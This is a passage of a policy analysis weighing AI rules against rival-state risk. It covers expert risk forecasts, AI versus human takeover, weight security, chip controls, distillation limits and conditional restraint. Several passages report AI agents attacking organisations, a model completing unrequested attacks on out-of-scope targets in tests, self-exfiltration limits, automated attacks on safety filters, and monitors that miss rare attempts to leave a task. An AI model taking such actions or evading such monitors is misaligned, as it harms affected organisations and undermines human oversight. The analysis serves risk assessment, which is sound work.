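(The 17 per cent comes from adding back the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report.)

Adding these figures together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a competitor, and a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen that kills two million people. That disaster belongs under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons, so a sum would count it three times. Taken at face value, the five figures allow any overall probability from 21.5 per cent, if every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, to about 94 per cent, if no catastrophe fell into more than one category. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn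 of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers also advise against combining the figures.

The figures are also expert beliefs, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. An average of 21.5 per cent could come from a panel that broadly agreed, or from one in which four-fifths saw almost no danger and the rest were nearly certain of disaster. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. They give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but this describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it.

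The panel may have been too pessimistic. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI risk rather than a record of accurate predictions, and some had nominated themselves. Experts in a subject also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. But the panel finished before the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations, and the same people might be more worried now.

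The second column of probabilities is more interesting for the decision rule. The experts thought mitigations would cut the risk of AI pursuing its own goals by 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the worked example. But each expert imagined their own package of measures, so the 8 points is not an estimate of what a release hold or a development limit would achieve. The survey also didn't ask what the measures would cost.

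The survey also had no question about what happens if one country acts alone. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's own summary, notes that the world might still be at risk from dangerous AI if only one country regulated it. None of the 24 categories is domination by a rival state. The closest, power centralization, also includes power held by domestic companies. The survey can therefore help with *c* and *m* but is almost no help with *r*.

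MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, as saying that people would treat a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is a good reason to look for safeguards, but it can't settle the choice between two AI rules if both leave an intolerable risk. Nuclear power is different because a country can decline to build a power station without worrying that a rival will use its own reactor to conquer it.

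### Forecasts of worse disasters

Other forecasts are far lower, partly because they concern much worse events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

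| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The tournament's 12 per cent and the Delphi study's 21.5 per cent concern disasters of very different sizes, over periods that end 70 years apart, so they don't show that experts roughly agree. For 2030, the tournament's expert figure is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure, for a disaster roughly 800 times as deadly. The tournament figures are also medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very pessimistic people can raise.

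These differences don't explain why the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question, gave estimates for 2030 that differed 35-fold. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a 2023 follow-up that brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed so strongly about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. An official who relies on either group's estimate is taking a side in a dispute between well-informed people.

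Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, under which 20 per cent and 2 per cent would count as consistent.

A survey is easier to use when it asks about harms of different sizes separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI in particular. It has separate questions about smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime, and democratic decline. An official can then decide how much weight to give each harm, instead of accepting a scale that treats a financial loss as equal to mass death.

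The formula uses only changes in risk, but a rule can't remove more risk than exists. If the superforecasters were right about 2030, no rule could lower the risk of an AI disaster on that scale by more than 0.01 points by then, so a rule that raised the probability of a rival gaining dominance, with equally bad results, by 0.02 points would do more harm than good. If the Delphi panel is right about lesser catastrophes, a rule could remove much more risk.

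### Extinction and authoritarian rule

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the rule, because they may disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. If we set aside lost benefits, the formula depends on how bad a rival's dominance would be compared with losing control.

If *C* stands for human extinction, then *R* is greater than *C* only if living under a dominant rival would be worse than extinction. Few people would choose death over dictatorship for everyone, though some might choose it for themselves. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should therefore accept the rule in the worked example, even at the lower threshold of 1.6.

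However, a catastrophic loss of control may be much less bad than extinction. Suppose one in ten such catastrophes kills everyone and the other nine are each a hundredth as bad. The average is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

or about a ninth as bad as extinction. If permanent domination by a rival is half as bad as extinction, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 4.6 times as bad as the average loss of control, and the example's rule fails.

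A rival's dominance could likewise mean anything from lost markets to conquest. Debaters often compare the worst version of the danger they fear with a typical version of the other one. The Delphi scale doesn't help with this comparison because it puts a million deaths, "authoritarian lock-in" (a dictatorship nobody can remove) and a threat to humanity's existence in the same category. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

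Losing control might also leave people alive but ruled by AI systems. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks this could plausibly be better than rule by a person or small group who had used AI to seize power. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a random person would, partly because he sees current models as more patient and honest than people. He presents this as a rough research note and is not very confident in its methods.

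A person who took over the world would probably be worse than average, which strengthens Davidson's argument. But an AI that took over would also be atypical. It would have defied the people who trained it, so the good behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence about how it would rule. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a commenter recalled that several people on the forum had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

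A laxer rule could also lead to authoritarian government at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could destroy democracy in the winning country. If they are right, the left side of the formula needs another term for any reduction in the probability of a domestic takeover under the stricter rule. Counting only foreign domination would make the stricter rule look worse than it is.

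### Harm that nobody can undo

Extinction is permanent, but past dictatorships have ended, often because rulers needed soldiers and workers who could turn against them. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is widely distributed today because economies and states need people's labour, thought and consent. A dictator whose police, army and workforce were mostly AI systems would need these far less, so the history of dictatorship may be a poor guide to how long such a regime would last.

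Most people think it reasonable to give extra weight to irreversible harm, because nobody can correct it after learning more. Some extra weight makes sense if *C* counts only the people an AI disaster would kill at once, but it counts the same loss twice if *C* already includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent.

A lost lead in AI may be recoverable before recursive self-improvement takes hold, but perhaps not afterwards. The same three-month delay could therefore have a small *R* in one year and a very large *R* a few years later.

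### The cost of waiting

Stricter rules may also delay benefits that save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people who are alive now, and supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once lengthens the average life if

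(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

where *x* is the probability that it immediately kills everyone. The limit depends on the huge gain he assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33 per cent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but most rules only delay a launch. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 20 per cent. If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant chance of dying each year, that chance is 2.5 per cent, so a one-year delay lengthens the average life only if safety work cuts the risk of extinction by about 2 percentage points. The actual death rate is about 170,000 people a day, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, a cut of about half a percentage point would be enough.

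In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is no more than a few years. Long delays make most sense when safety work advances fairly slowly. If it advances fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly advances at all, waiting achieves little. For many settings, he favours building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is closer to a release hold than to a development limit. He warns, however, that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

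Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts by counting only existing people, a view he doesn't fully endorse. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue for it, all things considered, but thought it could form part of a more plausible view. The paper also points out that if very long delays reduce the risk of extinction, they can be best for someone who counts future generations. An official's view on whether people who don't yet exist should count can therefore matter more than any estimate of what AI will do.

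Waiting also exposes people to dangers that advanced AI might reduce. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if much of that risk comes from AI, and to raise it if other sources, such as engineered pathogens, matter more. He adds that a stock of unused hardware could make AI more dangerous. Under a development limit, companies might keep buying chips they weren't allowed to use, and progress could jump when the limit ended.

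### Time that companies may waste

The benefit of a slowdown depends partly on what people do with the time. In the worked example, suppose the one-point fall in loss of control happens only if companies use the delay for safety work, which they do with probability *u*. The expected fall is then *u* points, but the rival gains the same ground either way. If losing control and rival dominance are equally bad, the rule is worth adopting only if

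*u* + 0.2 > 0.5, so *u* > 0.3

If dominance is twice as bad, *u* has to be above 0.8. The more an official fears the rival, the more certain they need to be that companies will use the time well.

A delay might have some value even if companies did no safety work during it. Hospitals could repair their software, and legislators could learn what existing models do. An official who expects these gains can count them as a separate reduction in risk, but shouldn't assume they would be as large as those from a serious safety programme.

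### Deciding when the probabilities are barely known

Many of these inputs are little better than guesses. Precaution alone cannot settle the choice, though some people appeal to it in response to this uncertainty. Precaution means that a government should avoid any action that might lead to catastrophe, and both the stricter and the laxer rule might lead to one.

Another response is to calculate the result under more than one plausible set of figures. In this example, which again uses invented figures, an official treats all three harms as equally bad but cannot decide between two accounts of what a rule would do.

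| Change in percentage points | Account in which the rule works well | Account in which it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss of control | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Fall in misuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rise in rival dominance | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Net harm removed | 2.0 | −0.7 |

Rejecting the rule would be 2 points worse than adopting it if the rule would have worked well, while adopting it would be 0.7 points worse than rejecting it if it worked badly. Someone using minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst possible mistake, would adopt the rule. Someone who assigns probabilities to the two accounts would adopt it if the favourable one was more than about 26 per cent likely.

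If a rival's dominance is three times as bad as the other harms, the net results become 1.6 and −2.7. Minimax regret now favours rejecting the rule, and the favourable account would have to be more than 63 per cent likely to justify adopting it. An official who uses minimax regret to avoid estimating probabilities must therefore still judge how bad the outcomes are.

Rough numbers can also make an argument easier to check. For example, *Against racing to AGI* lowers one of its scores for racing from 4 to 3 after arguing that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. The scores are subjective, but a reader who rejects that argument can change the 3 back to a 4 and see whether the conclusion still holds.

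Tiny probabilities of enormous harm need more care. If extinction counts as the loss of trillions of future lives, changing its probability by even a millionth of a percentage point can outweigh all the ordinary drawbacks of a rule. The same reasoning applies to a dictatorship that might last for millions of years, and nobody can tell which of these tiny changes in probability is larger. A comparison that depends on such small differences reflects the official's guesses more than any evidence.

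Better information may be worth waiting for. In the table, if all harms are equally bad and the two accounts are equally likely, adopting the rule reduces expected harm by 0.65 points. If the official could first find out which account was right, and adopt the rule only if it would work well, the reduction would be 1.0 points. Finding out first could therefore reduce expected harm by up to 0.35 points more, so the official should wait only if the delay added less expected harm than that.

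## Choosing safeguards that reduce one risk without raising the other

An official may find that a rule makes AI safer at home but helps a rival too much. Adding other safeguards could make the rule worth adopting. Some make it harder for the rival to catch up, so slowing down is less risky. Others make attacks harder regardless of which model the attacker uses, so it matters less if a strict rule drives people to unregulated models.

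### Protecting model weights

Theft of a frontier model's weights would increase the risks of both loss of control and misuse. A rival state that stole them would catch up immediately, leaving the country it robbed less time to spend on safety. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then run it unmonitored or pass it on. Most estimates put the American lead at under a year, so a theft now would erase months of advantage, though *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one could erase "potentially years".

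Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part of the work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while producing 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. The report also draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, based on the attackers each should usually stop.

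| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how much data can leave |
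| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Radically simpler systems, perhaps cut off from the internet |

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. A model trying to copy itself out would face the same delay. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues that companies should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. She doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

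Thiergart, who helps lead a task force on level 5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about level 3. These are outsiders' estimates, since companies keep the details secret. If these estimates are right, the weights are reasonably safe from terrorists but not from the Chinese government. That protection may not last. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous.

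The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a spy agency that stole weights would keep quiet about it. RAND does count at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time.

Better security slows research. Thiergart thinks the extreme secrecy of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that security clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign engineers. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much they slowed its work, and planned to run some models in isolation soon.

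Some loss of speed can be worthwhile. Suppose tighter security slows American research by 5 per cent, or 0.6 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a 6.5-month lead, the security is worth the delay that year if it prevents a theft that otherwise had more than about a 9 per cent chance of happening.

Level 5 is much further off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice doesn't reach it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that security against the most capable states could take many years. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends level 4 for the industry.

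Very strong security also has a drawback for people who, like Hendrycks and colleagues, rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival powers. If nobody could hack a data centre, a frightened rival could only do nothing or attack it physically.

Guarding a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal research methods. A person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent. But a rival that has the ideas still needs enough chips to use them.

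### Controlling and tracking chips

Chip controls lengthen America's lead over China, though they don't make any American system safer. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a development limit that halved American computing power would not change the lead if chip controls also halved Chinese computing power. Because Chinese developers publish many of their models, the controls should also delay the release of tools that terrorists can download.

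The best evidence that the export controls work comes from Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks he made to investors. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its AI customers, so his order alone would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. He had some reason to blame suppliers when explaining his company's position to investors, but no obvious reason to help the American case for controls.

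Chips still get through. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Renting is harder to stop than smuggling because the chips never have to enter China. Suppose rented foreign chips supply a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Cutting them off would raise the American advantage from 16-fold to 24-fold and add about 1.9 months to the lead:

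3.25 × log₂(24 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.9

The Commerce Department's November rule targets such rentals. The Trump administration had already refused applications covering more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance and Alibaba in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports.

But the same administration had loosened its controls on direct sales. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case. The conditions included independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even with the cap, the government had by May approved 272,000 chips for four companies that now appear on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military, according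 to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Only Tencent was on the list when its purchase was approved.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia didn't explain why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission from Beijing, which has restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

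The main argument against the controls, made by Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, is that shutting American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, since every blocked sale leaves Huawei with a customer. *Transformer* accepts that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but argues that timing matters more. The United States gains from the controls if the decisive years for AI come before Huawei catches up, but if those years come in the 2030s, the controls may have helped China become independent too early. Selling more chips might not prevent that, however, because Beijing has been turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell. China may want its own chips partly because Washington cut it off in 2022, but reopening sales now wouldn't undo that.

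The cost to American companies is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its chips. China has promised unspecified countermeasures. The controls also make China less willing to match an American slowdown, so they work best for a country that expects to slow down alone.

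Tracking would make the controls harder to evade. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report their location, records of who owns them, and checks that owners have destroyed obsolete ones. Such measures can show that a chip has left a warehouse in Malaysia for China, but not who is renting it over the internet, so data centres would also have to identify their customers. Enforcement also depends on officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export-control agency pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

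### Making models harder to copy

Limits on distillation are meant to deny Chinese companies the 6.5 months they may gain by training on American models' answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the agencies named six companies and that the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

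American developers now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and look for patterns of use that suggest copying. Besides the cut of 90 to 99 per cent that Anthropic claims, OpenAI reports, as ChinaTalk notes, that its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent. No outsider has confirmed either company's figures.

Even a large percentage cut may leave a lot of data. A 90 per cent cut in the 180 million messages that five Chinese companies collected would leave 18 million, slightly more than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Raising the cut to 99 per cent would make a large difference, leaving a tenth as many messages, but those 1.8 million would still be over twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to improve a small model substantially. DeepSeek picked its examples carefully, though, and harvested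 messages may be less useful.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers give people in China access to models, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that developers may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily but have more trouble stopping companies that buy other people's conversations. Hiding a model's reasoning also helps less in coding, the area Chinese companies seem to copy most, because the customer has to see the finished code and can run it to check that it works.

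If the defences worked completely, the best American product on sale under a six-month release hold would be about seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, instead of two weeks. The defences don't slow American research, so they are worth trying even if they only partly work. Their main drawback for safety is that outside researchers can no longer read models' full reasoning, which helped METR work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers could avoid this by giving approved evaluators access to it.

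### Deciding who gets which abilities

Developers can refuse dangerous requests from everyone, and they can check who their customers are and let trusted ones do more. These measures mainly lower the risk from terrorists and criminals. They do little to shrink a developer's lead, because it can keep improving its models and selling most of their abilities. Identity checks also make its models harder to copy.

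Anthropic filters requests that could help someone make biological weapons, and exempts some trusted users. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to attack these filters and find weaknesses. It also built an automated attacker and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings, and took one or two days each time, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can therefore find weak points much sooner, but the result also implies that other people with a capable model could eventually automate the same search.

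Hacking needs a different approach because defenders use the same skills as attackers. The two leading American companies have tried different versions of restricted access.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public so that selected organisations could fix flaws first, but the restriction partly failed almost at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on launch day through a contractor's access. The group could use the model but did not steal its weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

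OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but withholds some of its abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This loses fewer sales than Anthropic's approach and gives ordinary customers the benefits sooner. It also depends more on filters, because an attacker who defeats them already has access to the model.

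Limiting unfiltered models to trusted users guards against misuse, but it still carries some risk. AISI tested Astra before its release with the hacking filters off, and in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3 per cent. A bank that receives an unfiltered model to test its own defences therefore needs to contain it, or the safeguard could increase the risk of losing control.

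Early access helps most when it goes to people who maintain widely used software. If a browser company uses the model to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals without access to the model. A bank given access would mostly protect itself. On one test, open-weight developers took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview, so the organisations Anthropic gave early access may have had about that long to use their advantage.

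Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, Claude models mistook its work for hacking and refused to help. OpenAI offers vetted defenders more permissive models, which should reduce this problem for anyone who joined the scheme before an attack, but a small hospital probably hasn't joined.

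### Defences that work against any model

Fixing a server's security flaws makes it harder to break into, whether the attacker is a terrorist with a stolen model, a criminal with a foreign open-weight model or an AI agent that has escaped its developer. Such defences work even against models that escape regulation, because they hinder the attack itself. Their only drawback in the race with China is the money and engineers they use.

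Faster software patching is the most urgent safeguard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed working attack on it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that took 30 days to install fixes used to finish long before an attack arrived, in most cases. Now it would be exposed for nearly all 30 days. Cutting the delay to 15 days would halve its exposure, regardless of who trained the attacker's model.

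*AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and frequent critic of regulation, argues that AI that finds security flaws will favour defenders in the long run because they can repair what they find. Ng accepts that the period until then is dangerous and that the government should speed up defensive work. Some early experience supports him. Founders interviewed in Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* say that AI has partly replaced expensive security consultants and made constant monitoring affordable. One noted that many of the flaws AI finds are in older systems, so companies may need fewer repairs once they have fixed those.

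These are technology companies, though, whose engineers can install a fix the same day. Ng's argument is weaker for a hospital scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates. Early access to a frontier model does little for such equipment unless somebody pays to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

Screening DNA orders works at a step that a chatbot can't perform. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can check each order against the genes of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. In the earlier example, AI raised the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent. If screening stopped half the groups, the chance would fall to 0.7 per cent, lower than it was without AI. A rule that halved the increase from AI would lower the chance only to 1.2 per cent.

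Nobody knows whether screening DNA orders would stop half of real attackers. It fails if a company doesn't screen, if the customer can make the DNA on their own machine, or if the order doesn't resemble anything on the list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions. Compulsory screening would solve the problem of companies that don't screen, but only in the countries that required it.

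Pandemic preparedness limits the harm if other safeguards fail. Early detection, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would help against any outbreak, including a natural one, so they are worth having even if AI never helps a terrorist. But these defences are slow. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Amodei warns that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and that the worst biological attacks would be far more severe than the worst cyberattacks. Better defences can therefore justify looser rules on hacking tools sooner than on biological ones.

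These defences offer little protection against a rival state that builds better weapons or a misaligned system that does harm by another route. They ease the conflict over misuse by non-state actors much more than the conflict over which state leads in AI.

### Open-weight models

Open weights are the hardest case for both loss of control and misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most safeguards stop working, and any fault that testers missed becomes permanent. As RAND points out, securing particular copies also no longer has any value.

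There are still good reasons to allow open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model in July supports their argument. Independent researchers can also examine the weights directly for signs of misalignment, which few outsiders can do with Claude or GPT. And if customers can download a good model for free, a few companies can't control the technology. Ng has long complained about lobbying to suppress open models.

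Many of these companies have something to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, competes with them.

Helping defenders is a strong reason to publish model weights when a company can run its own model and needs it immediately. It is a weaker reason to publish models with the most dangerous abilities, because vetted access to a closed model could serve most defenders without giving criminals the same tool. Outside scrutiny is also a weaker reason to publish these models, because a developer could let selected researchers examine the weights privately. However, the developer would then be choosing its own critics, and fewer people would examine the model.

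How much danger a newly published model adds depends on what people can already download. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on a test of hacking ability. An American company that publishes a model scoring 95 gives attackers almost nothing new, while one that publishes a model scoring 130 may give them several months of progress at once. A rule could let the first company publish freely and make the second wait until its model passed safety tests or an equally capable one was already available. Open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months in hacking, so the wait would often be short. The United States would lose little of its lead under this rule, because its top companies already keep most of their best weights private.

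This rule is weak because the most permissive developer in the world sets the limit. If Z.ai publishes a model scoring 130, the American company may do the same the next day, and neither has to ask whether 130 is safe. A fixed ceiling would avoid that, but it would bind only American developers, and users who wanted a higher-scoring model would download a Chinese one. The United States might also lose the customers and programmers who build on open models to China, as Leavy fears.

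Testing a model before publication is the least an official could ask for, since it is the last chance to find a fault. But the White House told developers that its voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). This exempts the models for which a missed fault does the most lasting harm.

No American rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Chip controls and limits on copying may delay the next model, but officials should assume that models with the hacking abilities American companies restrict today will be free to download within months. They should have software repaired by then.

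### How much each safeguard eases the conflict

This ranking is for an official who wants to reduce the risk of losing control without helping either kind of adversary. It is a judgment based on uneven evidence, especially in the lower rows.

| Rank | Safeguard | Loss of control | Misuse by non-state actors | American lead | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Securing model weights | Lower | Lower | Protected, at some cost in research speed | State hackers get in, or ideas leak instead |
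| 2 | Chip controls and tracking | Lower only if companies use the time for safety | Lower later, as foreign open models arrive later | Longer | Smuggling, rented chips, official exemptions |
| 3 | Patching, DNA screening and pandemic preparedness | Lower for escaped systems that hack or spread disease | Lower, whatever the model | Little change | Slow adoption; gaps abroad |
| 4 | Access by user, with early access for defenders | Little change, or higher if trusted users can't contain the model | Lower for months | Slightly longer | Stolen accounts, beaten filters, foreign substitutes |
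| 5 | Limits on distillation | Lower only if companies use the time for safety | Slightly lower | Longer if they last | Resellers and bought conversations |
| 6 | Limits on publishing weights | Slightly lower | Lower only above the best foreign open model | Unclear | Users switch to Chinese models |

Protecting model weights from theft comes first because the other ways of gaining time depend on it. A lead gained through chip controls is worth little if a spy can copy the leading model, and a release hold keeps a finished model inside the company, where it could be stolen, for six more months. Protecting the weights also lowers the risks of both loss of control and misuse by adversaries, even if the government adopts no other rule.

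The next two priorities depend on the rule. For a limit on development, chip controls matter more than patching or DNA screening, because the main danger is that China overtakes. For a hold on release, which barely affects who has the best finished model, defences outside AI should move up to second place and early access for defenders to third. Under such a hold, developers could first give the model to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and hospital software, and release it to everyone else only after those maintainers had shipped their fixes.

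Limits on distillation could move much higher in the ranking. If they recovered all 6.5 months, they would add as much to the lead as halving China's computing power twice, with less harm to American chipmakers. They rank fifth because the figures come from the companies that built the limits, and copiers have had only a few months to respond.

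## Making restraint depend on evidence and on what rivals do

Copiers may evade the limits on distillation within months, and Chinese chipmakers may eventually catch up, so a rule that suits conditions in January could be too lax or too strict by December. A government can allow for this with conditional restraint, a rule that tightens when a model crosses a danger threshold and loosens when safeguards prove effective or a rival catches up.

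AI companies already promise that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, they will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises if-then commitments and admits that they are often vague and thinly justified. He compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he would rather have rough rules soon and revise them often. But a company that is free to correct its promise can also weaken it when keeping it becomes expensive.

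### A sample rule and its weak points

Here is a conditional version of the development limit, with invented thresholds.

| Part | What the rule provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents running a new model keep control of a test network for 48 hours while defenders try to remove them | The model is dangerous in some other way, such as helping to design pathogens |
| Restriction | The developer may not train a more capable model or use this one for automated research | The developer calls the research ordinary engineering |
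| Test for lifting it | Monitors catch every attempt to leave the assigned task in 1,000 runs | The monitors miss rare attempts, or the developer retries until it passes |
| Rival clause | The limit shrinks to a 60-day wait if the American lead in hacking ability falls below three months | Officials misjudge the lead |
| Decision-maker | CAISI, the government's testing centre, within 30 days | CAISI lacks staff or gives in to political pressure |
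| Expiry | 12 months, unless Congress renews it | The rule lapses while the danger is growing |

The rule for lifting the limit needs to cap retries or require more runs after each failure. If attempts slip past the monitors in 0.3 per cent of runs, the developer has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test on a single try. But if it can make small changes and try ten times, its chance of passing at least once is about 40 per cent.

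A trigger based on general ability would cover more dangers than one based on hacking, but it needs a measure that works across companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

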